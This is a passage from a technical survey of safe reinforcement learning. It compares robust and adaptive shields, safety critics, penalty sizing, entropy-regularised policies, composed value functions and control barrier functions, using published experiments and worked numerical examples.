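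Collecting the data can be dangerous. A real robot that tried the short way 3,700 times would fall about 185 times. In its experiments, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* draws the samples from a simulator of the same environment it uses to test the shield. An engineer who does this for a real robot gets intervals for the simulator and must still show that the simulator matches the building.

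No number of trials can prove that an outcome is impossible. After 3,700 trials without a fall, the upper end of the interval is still 0.1%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lets the engineer rule outcomes out either by already knowing which transitions are possible or by assuming that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. If this minimum is 1%, about 370 trials of an action with the same result are enough to rule out any other outcome at 95% confidence. If the minimum is one in a million, this takes 3.7 million trials. The data cannot confirm the minimum itself, so the model may still omit a rarer outcome.

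*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses intervals for an agent that learns only from a fixed dataset. It also computes the shield from the worst case, and its model assigns a probability of exactly zero to transitions that do not exist.

### When shields trust point estimates

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares robust shields with shields that treat the observed frequencies as exact. It tests them on two versions each of a data-buffer task, a grid world with bombs and a game like *Pac-Man*. Each shield is built from 10 to 20,000 samples per state and action.

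Shields based on point estimates often broke the risk bound when the number of samples was small or moderate, though their agents frequently earned high rewards. In the *Pac-Man* task, for example, the agent collected many coins but the ghost caught it too often. Robust shields kept to the bound. With little data they were overly strict and their agents earned less, but with more data the rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

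Sometimes the robust method could not produce a shield. In the version of *Pac-Man* where the player slips, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no policy met the bound in the worst case. An engineer can infer from this failure that more data is needed, but would get no such warning from a shield based on point estimates.

The measurements are too coarse to confirm the strictest bounds. The researchers averaged over three training runs and measured safety on 15 episodes at a time. An agent that the ghost catches in 10% of games has about a 21% chance of surviving 15 in a row, so a short test can miss a violation of the 5% bound. The case for robust shields therefore rests mainly on the theorem. The other shields' failures are easier to establish because they were frequent.

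### Shields that learn while the system runs

A robust shield can be ready before training starts only if someone has already collected the data. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) instead build the shield while the agent learns. The engineer lists the possible transitions but not their probabilities. The agent counts the transitions that occur, and after every 1,000 episodes a program re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

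The shield allows an action if the agent can then keep the risk over the next 100 steps at or below 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's. Because this is a threshold shield, it would not guarantee a 5% bound on risk over the whole run even with perfect estimates.

Early in training, the estimates are so uncertain that almost any action could be dangerous. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A pessimistic shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action. The agent then never tries it, so the interval never narrows, and the shield may permanently block an action whose true risk is below the limit. An optimistic shield uses the lower bound and allows the action.

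Brorholt and colleagues mostly use pessimistic shields, but on 5% of steps the agent picks a random action without consulting the shield, so no safety guarantee covers those steps. The random actions help the agent discover better routes. In two of the five test environments, the agent found less rewarding routes when the shield also restricted exploration.

Each version had 100 training runs in environments with between 202 and 2,000 states. Without a shield, the final policy failed in 40.1% of episodes in a task with a choice of two roads, and in 99.2% in a task where the agent flies near a gravity well. With the standard adaptive shield, these figures fell to 0% and about 4%. With a shield based on the true probabilities, the failure rate in the gravity task was 4.5%, so using a learned model instead made little difference to safety in that task.

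The results were worse in a task where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random. The final policy failed in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. Learning the other aircraft's behaviour takes a lot of data, and the shield mostly had to fall back on the least risky actions. Pessimism could even make the policy less safe, because the agent had the most data on the first route it found. That route therefore looked safer than unexplored ones, and the shield kept the agent on it.

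Computing a new shield every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the failure rate in the aircraft task from 8.3% to 12.9%. Even with correct probabilities, a shield can't prevent a danger that lies beyond the steps it calculates. In the task with two roads, which takes 100 steps, shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer allowed the dangerous road, and the agent failed in 40.1% of episodes, as often as without a shield.

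### Learning the transitions as well

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, start without even a list of possible transitions. Their program records each sequence of actions and observations as a path in a tree. It then turns the tree into a finite automaton by merging branches that have behaved alike for long enough. It computes a zero-risk shield from this automaton and updates it as new data arrives.

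Merging lets the shield generalize. If a robot has hit a wall after turning left in one corridor, the shield can block a left turn in another corridor that has behaved the same way so far. But merging too early can make a safe action look dangerous, so when episodes are short, the algorithm requires a longer stretch of matching behaviour before merging.

Transitions that the agent has never tried count as safe, since the agent could not explore otherwise. The agent may therefore have to make a mistake before the shield can prevent similar ones. The cautious rule for a zero-risk shield is the opposite, to include every transition that might exist.

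Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe if the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do. They also argue that the shield becomes safe in the limit if the agent eventually tries every available action and the episodes are long enough to reach every state. Neither result bounds the number of accidents before then. The method also assumes that the system is deterministic once the actions of the agent and its surroundings are known, and they adapted their test environments to fit this assumption.

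The shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in all seven tasks. The number fell by about 77% in a car-racing game, but only from about 7,000 to 5,600 in a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot. The final policies in that grid world were also slightly less safe, completing 73% of test episodes without undesired behaviour, compared with 80% for agents trained without a shield. In a taxi task, training with the shield raised this share from 57% to 100%.

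### Replacing the model with a critic

A third method, *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), uses no model. It trains a critic, a neural network that estimates the lowest expected cost the agent can still achieve after each action. As with other budget shields, the state includes the cost that the agent may still incur. If the estimated cost of the policy's proposed mixture of actions exceeds this budget, the shield adds enough of the action with the lowest estimated cost to bring the mixture back within it.

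The safety guarantee depends on the accuracy of the critic. If its estimates are never off by more than Δ, the expected discounted cost is at most

budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor for costs. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the permitted cost, which doubles a budget of 10. If a fall costs 1 and the engineer wants to exceed the budget by no more than 0.01, the critic's error must be at most 0.00005. Here Δ is the largest error for any state and action, so testing the critic only in states the agent usually visits is not enough. The bound also limits an expected discounted cost, not the probability of a fall.

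The bound also holds in random environments, but the proof that the shield permits an optimal policy assumes deterministic ones. With a known model, a policy can assign a separate budget to each possible next state. ProSh has no list of possible next states, so its policy chooses one budget for each action, and the critic's estimates determine how much of it each outcome receives. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning a better division of the budget as future work.

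In six simulated robot tasks, each with three training runs, ProSh usually kept the average cost below the limit. It did so throughout training in two running and hopping tasks, and after a few steps in two tasks where a robot circles an area without leaving it. In the hardest tasks, where a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread across runs extended above it. One other algorithm was consistently safe in those tasks, but it earned very little reward.

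These results show that a learned critic can be accurate enough to control average costs in practice, but they do not guarantee that a hard constraint holds, because an engineer cannot check Δ without knowing the true costs that the critic is meant to estimate.

### The case for the entropy bonus

An agent's training environment rarely matches the real one exactly. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose equipment ages or breaks, and notes that such differences can cause constraint violations as well as lower rewards. Soft policies have an advantage here because training with an entropy bonus makes them less dependent on a single way of doing a task.

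*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) provides the best theoretical support. It proves that training with an entropy bonus maximizes a lower bound on the worst-case return across a set of environments whose transition probabilities are close enough to those in training. This set grows with the policy's entropy, so the bound covers larger changes at a higher temperature.

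Their experiments illustrate the benefit. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained without an entropy bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the soft policy used many routes and often got around it. In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and they searched for the most harmful way to move the hole. Both policies coped with small shifts, only the soft policy succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither coped with larger shifts.

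A guarantee on return does not limit violations, however. Suppose a robot earns one point for each of 100 steps, and a fall ends the run. If worn brakes give it a 10% chance of falling at the end of step 90, its expected return drops only from 100 to 99. A robot that falls at the end of step 99 in every run also has a return of 99. A guarantee that the expected return is at least 99 therefore permits either a 10% or a 100% chance of falling.

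Massiani and colleagues make the same distinction. They use "robustness" to mean continuing to satisfy the constraint when the dynamics change, and they tested it with noisy motor commands.

An engineer can derive a limit on violations from a guarantee on return if falls are expensive enough. Let R be the highest possible return of any run, G the guaranteed expected return, and L the least that a run with a fall loses compared with R. Then

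P(fall) ≤ (R − G)/L

If the highest possible return R is 1,000, a fall lowers the return by at least 500 points, and the guarantee is 950, then the chance of a fall is at most 10%. To reduce that limit to 0.1%, the guarantee would have to be within half a point of R. A lower bound that covers many different environments is unlikely to be that close, since ordinary differences in performance can easily lower the return by more than half a point.

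The theorem also has conditions that fit safety poorly. Rewards must be positive, so the designer cannot simply subtract a penalty for falling. To protect the return for one reward function, the agent must train on a different, more pessimistic one:

(1/T) · log(reward) + entropy of the next state

where T is the length of the run. The second term gives the agent a bonus for entering states where the outcome is unpredictable. Eysenbach and Levine include it because an adversary finds it harder to exploit such states, but a robot that must not fall has good reason to avoid a floor where it might slip in any direction. The term makes no difference if every state is equally random. Otherwise the designer needs to know something about the dynamics to compute it.

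The permitted changes are also limited only on average. Eysenbach and Levine describe this limit as a budget that an adversary can use for small changes in many states or large changes in a few. If one patch of floor beside a stairwell becomes wet, the change is large but affects only a few states.

Even for return, more entropy is not always better. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures how much noisy observations harm control of two chaotic systems. As the entropy bonus increased, robustness kept improving in one system but improved and then got worse in the other. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that the bonus can also lead training to worse policies in complex control problems. An engineer who raises the temperature to guard against model errors therefore has to test whether doing so helps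 in that system.

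## What each approach costs in task performance, modelling and computation

A hard constraint can lower the reward a policy earns, and enforcing it takes modelling work and computing time. Most of the evidence on reward comes from experiments that compare an agent trained with a shield to one trained on the same task without a shield or with a penalty instead.

### Three shields on two balancing tasks

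*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of shield for absolute constraints. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, projection moves it to the nearest safe action, and masking is a pre-shield. The agents had to keep a pendulum upright or hold a simulated quadrotor in place while bounded disturbances pushed it. The researchers trained five standard algorithms ten times each and gave all three shields the same set of viable states.

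No shielded agent broke the constraint, while unshielded agents broke it during training, even after their rewards had levelled off. Shielded agents also earned more reward at the start and learned about as fast as unshielded agents, or faster. Replacement gave the highest average reward and intervened least. Projection often left the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remained on the next step, and small numerical errors sometimes left the projection with no solution.

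In this benchmark, agents did best when they lost a fixed amount of reward each time the shield intervened. With this penalty, they earned more reward on average than unshielded agents on the quadrotor task. In their 2025 survey, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the executed action instead. In the benchmark, this helped with projection but impaired training with replacement. The impairment was clearest for proximal policy optimization, which assumes that the current policy chose the actions it learns from, because the replacement actions were chosen at random.

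These tasks understate how much reward a shield can lose. The reward is highest at the balance point, which is well inside the safe set, so a policy can stay safe with little loss of reward. The unshielded agents also had no penalty for violations, so the benchmark doesn't test how well an agent would do with a well-chosen penalty.

### Shields against penalties

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tests shields in a lava world, where an agent on a slippery tile has a 10% chance of slipping in the direction the tile tilts. Every agent, shielded or not, earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. Over five training runs, agents with shields at thresholds of 1% and 0.1% earned high rewards early and had few accidents, while the unshielded agent kept having accidents.

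But the penalty was small, and the study did not test a larger one. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, an agent with these rewards would accept up to a 9% risk of entering lava to save 20 steps. Some of the unshielded agent's accidents may therefore have come from risks that were worth taking under its reward.

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on tasks that included keeping a ball bouncing, following another car closely and running an oil pump. The researchers repeated each setting ten times and tested every agent on 1,000 runs. Higher penalties made the agents safer but did not guarantee safety. In the ball task, an agent trained with a shield learned a simpler strategy, and learned it faster, because it never explored the dangerous states.

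*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties and expected-cost limits on two simulated city maps. At each decision, the agent chooses a direction and travels to the next intersection. It earns 1 point for reaching its goal, discounted by the length of the trip, and a violation ends the episode. On the large map, the safe route requires a long detour. On the small map, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it cannot always stop in time.

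The table shows some of the settings tried before the main comparison. The cost-limit method adjusts the penalty during training, and the step size controls how fast the penalty changes.

| Setting | Large map: return | Large map: violations | Small map: return | Small map: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.1 | 0 | 140 | 0.72 | 112 |
| Penalty of 0.9 | 0 | 147 | 0.70 | 94 |
| Cost limit of 0, step size 0.01 | 0.61 | 817 | 0.74 | 88 |
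| Cost limit of 0, step size 0.15 | 0 | 206 | 0.70 | 86 |

On the large map, the agents with few violations never reached the goal. This happened with all six penalties between 0.1 and 1, although an agent with no penalty solved the task. The penalised agents were probably penalised long before they first found the goal, and learned to stay away from it. A violation count is therefore hard to interpret without the return.

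Ascari and colleagues' own method trains a critic to estimate the probability that a whole trip to the next intersection will be safe. In the main comparison, with ten training runs per method, agents that learned this critic during training solved both maps and had fewer violations than the cost-limit method, by 83% on the large map and 80% on the small one. On the small map, they had 79% fewer violations than agents with penalties and 75% fewer than agents whose shield checked only the next step. A critic trained in advance cut violations by 98% to 99% on the small map, but it needs experience collected beforehand.

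The method does not enforce a hard constraint, because it only multiplies the policy's probability for each trip by the trip's estimated probability of being safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that 90% of the time the policy picks a trip with a 5% chance of being safe, and otherwise it picks a perfectly safe trip. After the correction, it still picks the dangerous trip 31% of the time.

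### How large a penalty has to be

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a formula for a penalty that makes the optimal policy as safe as the environment allows. It applies when a forbidden outcome ends the run. The reward for that outcome should be just below

(R_min − R_max) · D/C

or below R_min, if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of a run under any policy that eventually ends it. C, the controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, one finds the state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest of these differences.

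In the delivery example, with rewards between −1 and 0, D is 9 and C is about 0.045, so the formula gives a penalty of about 200. Without an entropy bonus, any penalty above 46 keeps the robot off the short way. The formula's value is therefore sufficient here but larger than necessary, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues present it as the exact threshold.

C is hard to compute because it depends on every policy, so the practical algorithm leaves it out and sets the penalty using the difference between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far. Leaving out C is reasonable in deterministic environments, where it is 1. In random environments, the penalty grows as the agent has more accidents, so the agent learns how large the penalty should be only by failing.

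The algorithm was tested on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles, with ten training runs per method. Agents trained with two standard algorithms for limiting expected cost, with the limit set to zero, collided about as often as an agent whose only safety measure was a 1-point penalty for a collision. All three methods led to short, risky routes. The learned penalty greatly reduced collisions but also lowered the return.

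Choosing a huge penalty as a precaution can slow learning and may make it unstable. In a grid world with lava, penalties that were too small led to accidents, and large ones made the agent take longer to learn. This result is not evidence of instability, but the learning rule suggests how it can arise. With a learning rate of 0.1, one fall into the lava on the short route lowers that route's estimated value by about 10 points if the penalty is 100, and by about 100 points if it is 1,000. A run of safe trips then restores most of the lost value. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so each jump can also disturb the estimated values of harmless states, where the best two actions may differ by only a point or two.

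### What a shield does to learning

An agent with a shield loses whatever reward the blocked actions would have earned, but it wastes less of its training on failed runs. If a goal is 50 steps away and an untrained agent has a 5% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, it survives long enough to reach the goal in 8% of runs. A shield that prevents these mistakes raises this to 100%.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) also states that shields make collecting experience more efficient, but that an inaccurate shield can remove the best safe action. A strict shield can do the same. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) experimented with a version of the video game *Snake* in which two snakes race to eat their own apples and can make each other crash. A shield that blocked every move with more than a 1% risk of a collision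 sometimes kept the snake from its apples, which gave the rival time to finish first.

Overall, the shield helped as long as it stayed on. In 100 test games, a simple learner that trained with the shield and kept it won 96, while one that trained without it won 54. The researchers then trained neural networks for 270,000 steps and tested each over 1,000 games, with and without the shield. Two networks also lost 100 points for every move the shield blocked.

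| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield with a 1% threshold | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with a 1% threshold and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with a 50% threshold and penalties | 741 | 925 |

A network trained behind the shield had no collisions during training, so it did not learn to avoid them. Penalizing blocked moves helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty applies to a move that might lead to a collision later, rather than to the move that directly causes it.

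With the shield on, the four networks did about equally well, and most of the differences could be due to chance. The main drawback of training behind a shield is therefore that the policy comes to depend on it. If the shield fails or someone removes it, the policy may be more dangerous than one that learned from its own accidents. The table covers only one policy per row, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

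### Shields against composed soft value functions

No published experiment appears to compare a shield with composed soft value functions on the same task. The penalty experiments come closest, but their agents learned the complete reward directly, so the results do not show how much composition can dilute a penalty that worked well on its own.

For the delivery example, the table gives each policy's calculated chance of a fall over all three legs and its expected return, excluding penalties and entropy bonuses. The soft policies use τ = 1.

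| Method | Chance of a fall | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 14.3% | −2.85 |
| Zero-risk shield | 0% | −9 |
| Shield with a risk budget of 10% | 10% | −4.56 |
| Soft policy with a penalty of 100 | 0.8% | −8.64 |
| Average of those soft values with a task that ignores falls | 5.9% | −6.46 |

The composed policy has an expected return of −6.46, only slightly worse than the −6.32 of the best policy with the same 5.9% risk. But the designer had chosen a penalty that kept the risk at 0.8%, and averaging raised it sevenfold without anyone deciding that the increase was acceptable. The designer could raise the penalty again, but would have to repeat the calculation whenever the combination of tasks changes.

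This example leaves out the difficulties of learning, since every value in it is exact. It also has only one hazard and one choice per leg. A useful experiment would train both methods on several hazards and many combinations of goals, and report each method's risk and return.

### What someone has to supply

Both methods need labels for the forbidden outcomes, but otherwise they need different information.

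| Requirement | Shield | Composed soft value functions |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of observations into model states | Yes | No |
| List of possible transitions | Yes | No, if the agent can learn from experience |
| Transition probabilities | Only for a risk bound above zero | No, but training must reflect the real ones |
| Penalty and temperature | No | Yes |
| Dynamics shared by all tasks | Only the part that affects safety | All dynamics |
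| Training | A policy for each task | A value function for each basic task |

Writing the safety model is usually the hardest part of building a shield. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, it requires knowledge of specialised modelling languages and the judgement to leave out details that do not matter for safety. The paper's tool generates the model automatically for its own grid worlds, but in other environments an engineer has to write it, along with a function that maps each observation to a state of the model. For a robot that moves continuously, this function must round positions and speeds to the model's values. Krasowski and colleagues add that the perception system needs checking too, because a shield relies on the state it is given.

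Composition avoids this work but needs a penalty, and the right penalty can depend on the task. In the delivery example, without an entropy bonus, the penalty needed to keep the robot off the short way on every leg rises by 3 points with each added leg, from 46 for three legs to 337 for a hundred. If an engineer tested short routes and set the penalty to 50, the robot would take risks at the start of long ones, because an early fall would spare it many steps. A zero-risk shield blocks the short way regardless of the route's length.

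The methods also differ in what the engineer must redo when something changes.

| Change | Shield | Policy behind the shield | Composed soft value functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination of known goals | Keep | Train again | Apply the formula |
| Entirely new goal | Keep | Train again | Train one more value function |
| New forbidden area | Recompute from the same model | Train again if reward drops too far | Retrain the avoidance component, or all of them if they share the penalty |
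| New probabilities, same possible transitions | Keep if zero-risk, otherwise recompute | Train again if reward drops too far | Retrain all components |
| New possible transition | Extend the model and recompute | Train again if reward drops too far | Retrain all components |

Composition does best in the first row, because a shield carries the constraint over to the new task but the agent still has to learn the task. Shields do better when the environment changes in ways that don't affect safety. If a heavier parcel makes a robot slower on the side of a building without stairs, every value function that includes that route becomes inaccurate, while the stairwell shield stays the same.

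For some agents, nobody can write a safety model. One example is a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running commands or sending messages. Its possible actions include almost any text, and nobody can list everything that a command might set in motion. A filter can still block certain commands, but like a shield that checks only the next step, it can miss a series of permitted commands that together cause harm. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that without a model of the safety-relevant dynamics, only methods without hard guarantees remain. Recent methods in control and navigation try to learn to predict safety beyond the next step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a critic to predict whether a system will stay safe over a fixed number of steps, then changes the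 proposed action as little as possible to satisfy that critic. Ascari and colleagues' critic also needs no model of the dynamics, but it does need a rule that judges the safety of each step. Applying either method to a language-model agent would require examples of harmful sequences or a reliable way to recognise harm after each step, and the agent's safety would still depend on how reliable the critic is.

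### Why safety models grow so large

A shield's model needs a state for every combination of the things that matter for safety. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, a robot has 10,000 positions, so the model needs 10,000 states. Adding one pedestrian raises that to 100 million, and adding a second raises it to a trillion. If the rule also depends on the past, as the water tank's three-second rule does, the number of states is multiplied by the number of different histories the shield must tell apart. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes a tool that still stores every state individually, which restricts it to small state spaces.

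Continuous systems need a further step because a position or speed can take infinitely many values. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* divides each variable into small intervals, making the state space a grid of cells. It then runs the removal algorithm on the cells, starting with those that contain a forbidden state. To find where an action leads, the program simulates it from a few evenly spaced points in each cell. The table shows the results for the bouncing ball, whose state is its height and speed.

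| Method | Cells | Time | Safety of the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 points per variable | 0.9 million | 2 minutes | Test found a violation |
| Simulation, 4 points per variable | 0.9 million | 2 minutes | No violation in a million episodes |
| Simulation, 4 points per variable | 3.6 million | 19 minutes | No violation in a million episodes |
| Simulation, 16 points per variable | 3.6 million | 56 minutes | No violation in a million episodes |
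| Full reachability analysis | 3.6 million | 41 hours | Proved |

The simulations save a great deal of time but cannot prove that the shield prevents every violation, since the program may miss a transition that starts between its sample points. An engineer who needs an absolute constraint has to run the slower analysis or find another way to cover the gaps. The tests are still strong evidence that violations are rare, because they used an agent that acted at random, which challenges a shield far more than a trained agent that already avoids danger.

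Finer grids quickly require much more computation. Halving the width of the intervals gives four times as many cells for the ball, but 64 times as many for a system with six variables. The quadrotor in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark has six variables, and dividing each into 100 intervals would give a trillion cells. They avoided the grid by describing the safe set with geometric shapes, but converting these shapes into the form their shields needed took too much computation for larger systems. They also note that Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a well-known exact method, becomes infeasible beyond four variables.

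Dividing the state space and the safety rule into parts, each with its own shield, can also help if the shields do not conflict. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* takes this approach.

### Computing the shield while the system runs

Another solution is to analyse only the states the agent might reach soon. On the 100 by 100 grid, a robot and a pedestrian can each reach at most 221 cells within ten steps, so the analysis covers at most about 49,000 combinations of their positions instead of 100 million.

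Könighofer and colleagues call this online shielding. Their example is a service robot that enters a corridor and has no decision to make until the next junction. As soon as the robot enters, the shield builds a small model for each action available at that junction. Each model includes everything the robot and the other agents could do over the next h steps. By the time the robot arrives, the shield has applied the usual threshold test to each action. If another agent makes a choice in the meantime, the shield can update its calculation from the new state, reusing much of the earlier work.

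In the *Snake* game, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about 3 seconds at worst. At close to 30 steps, the average rose above 10 seconds, and the longest calculations took minutes. Könighofer and colleagues cite an earlier shield for a similar game that took about six hours to compute. It looked only 10 steps ahead but covered every state in advance. The time saved is clearly large, though the exact ratio means little because the games and computers differed.

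The number of states in each small model is at most proportional to

h · l^(n₁ + n₂)

where l is the length of the snakes, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of junctions that the two snakes can reach within h steps. The size of the whole map does not appear in this formula, which is why the method suits large maps. But each additional junction multiplies the bound by l, and each additional snake adds another exponent. The method would work badly where the agent has to decide at every step, because the models would grow and the shield would have almost no time to analyse them.

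Online shielding also has no guaranteed maximum computation time, so the robot needs a safe way to wait if the result comes late. A service robot can easily wait at a junction, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't. A shield computed in advance responds faster because it only looks up a stored result. Online shielding ignores dangers more than h steps away and, like other threshold shields, doesn't bound the risk of the whole run.

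### Training time instead of analysis

Composed value functions need almost no computation for a new task. An agent with ten components evaluates ten functions for each action and combines the results with a formula. Most of the computation goes into training the components. In Ascari and colleagues' experiments, the unshielded agent took about ten minutes on a laptop to complete a full training run of 500,000 steps on the large map. At that rate, training ten components would take about an hour and a half, while training a separate policy for each of the 1,023 possible combinations of ten goals would take nearly a week. Shielded policies need this separate training unless they too can reuse earlier skills.

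Learning a neural safety critic alongside the policy made training take 36% longer on the large map and 77% longer on the small map. Training with a penalty took no longer than training without one, but Ascari and colleagues had to test six penalty values, with five runs each, to choose one. On the large map, none of those 30 runs produced an agent that reached the goal.

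## Using a shield and composed value functions together

Composing value functions reduces the training needed when the task changes, but it can dilute the penalty for a forbidden outcome. A shield's guarantee doesn't depend on the task's values, so a designer can use the shield to avoid forbidden outcomes and compose only the tasks' value functions. The most direct way to do this is to build the shield into the reference policy.

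### A reference policy with zeros

A policy that pays τ times the KL divergence for departing from a reference policy π₀ has the form

π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b π₀(b | s) · exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

If the reference policy π₀ is uniform, it cancels and the formula becomes the ordinary softmax. A zero-risk pre-shield sets π₀ to zero for every blocked action and rescales the rest. The exponential of a finite number is finite, so a blocked action keeps exactly zero probability for any finite values and any positive temperature.

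On the last delivery leg, an equal mixture of the avoidance values and the values that ignore falls gives −1.69 for the short way and −3 for the long way. With a uniform reference, the robot takes the short way 79% of the time. With a shielded reference, the weights are 0 · e^−1.69 = 0 for the short way and e⁻³ ≈ 0.05 for the long way, so the robot always takes the long way. Averages and minimums of finite values are finite, so no composition rule can give the short way a nonzero probability, and the avoidance component is no longer needed.

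The zero works like an infinite penalty on the action rather than on the fall. In Todorov's linearly solvable problems, the reference is a distribution over next states, and an infinite penalty for falling lets the controller act as if the robot will not slip. Deleting only the fall from that reference would have the same effect, so the designer has to delete every outcome of the short way, including the one in which the robot arrives safely.

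Mixing or multiplying finished policies also preserves the reference policy's zero probabilities if all the policies share that reference. If they don't, the result depends on whether they are mixed or multiplied. In the cell between the furnace and the stairwell, a policy with only the stairwell shield goes left into the furnace, and one with only the furnace shield goes right into the stairwell. An equal mixture does each half the time, so the robot always has an accident. The product gives both actions zero probability, so normalizing it would require dividing zero by zero.

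The same division by zero occurs whenever the shield blocks every action, as it does in a doomed state, so the designer still needs to specify an emergency action.

A risk bound above zero needs a different arrangement, because multiplication keeps a zero probability at zero but can raise a small one. Under a 10% bound, after the robot has taken the short way on two legs, the risk-budget shield lets it take the short way on the third at most 5.5% of the time. If an engineer puts 5.5% and 94.5% into the reference, the values of −1 and −3 for a task that ignores falls raise the probability of the short way to 30% at τ = 1, and the risk over the run to 11.1%. The shield must therefore check the probabilities of the finished policy.

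### Barrier functions as continuous shields

A robot that moves continuously has infinitely many states, so a table of allowed actions is impractical without a grid. A control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, avoids the grid. In its simplest form, the condition on the robot's input is

dh/dt ≥ −h

If h is the distance to a wall in metres and the controller sets the speed directly, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.1 metres per second from 10 centimetres. Without noise, it never reaches the wall. If the controller sets the acceleration, the engineer defines a second function, h₁ = dh/dt + h, and also applies the condition to h₁, which prevents the robot from approaching too fast to stop. A filter then replaces each proposed input with the closest one that satisfies the condition. For many robots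 the condition is linear in the input, so a computer can find this input many times per second. The engineer still has to find a function for which some input always satisfies the condition, just as the removal algorithm ensures that every viable state has an allowed action.

### Composing drone controllers and filtering the result

In 2021, Song and colleagues combined such a filter with Todorov's composition rule. They first solved two flight tasks, one with a target at (35, 28) and one with a target at (35, 14), and filtered each controller. To reach a new target, they mix the two controllers. The weight of each starts from

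exp(−½ · (d − dₖ)ᵀ P (d − dₖ))

where d is the new target, dₖ is the target of component k, and P sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. They rescale these weights to sum to 1 and multiply each by the component's desirability in the current state. A new target at (35, 21) is 7 units from both old ones, so the initial weights are equal and the desirabilities decide how the mixture shifts during the flight. A second filter then corrects the mixed input.

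This second filter checks the barrier condition in the drone's actual state. Averaging the components' inputs is guaranteed to preserve that condition only if both components respond to that state, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that their composite controller does not react to the new states it reaches. Suppose one component flies around an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. Each can safely fly at full speed once it is beside the obstacle, but a drone that averages those two inputs may still be in front of the obstacle and would fly straight into it. The second filter can also include an obstacle that neither component knew about.

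Filtering the components can also make their mixture suboptimal for the new task. Todorov's rule is exact for the optimal inputs that belong to each desirability function, and a filter can change those inputs. The constraint guarantee therefore has to come from the last filter, and the composed values are only a guide to where to fly.

In the first simulation, a single drone flew to one target ten times with the filter and ten times without it. The unfiltered controller was heavily penalized for entering an obstacle but did not reliably avoid the lowest one. The filtered drone kept its distance in every run. In a team of three drones, one sometimes hit an obstacle without the filter, but all three stayed outside the margin the researchers had set when the filter was on. A team of five then used composed controllers to fly to a new target. They avoided the obstacles but only came within an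 accepted distance of the target, partly because the rule cannot exactly combine the desirability, which changes over time. The researchers also ran several simulations and selected the best input for each drone, so a single attempt might do worse. The single drone's ten safe runs are limited evidence too, since a drone that crashes on 10% of flights has a 35% chance of completing ten safely.

### The probability-one claim

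Song and colleagues say that their filter keeps a drone in the safe set with probability one, despite random disturbances. They take this from Clark's theorem in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020), which adapts the barrier condition to noise by applying it to the average change in h. The theorem is false. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, which Clark wrote with So and Fan in 2023, gives a short counterexample.

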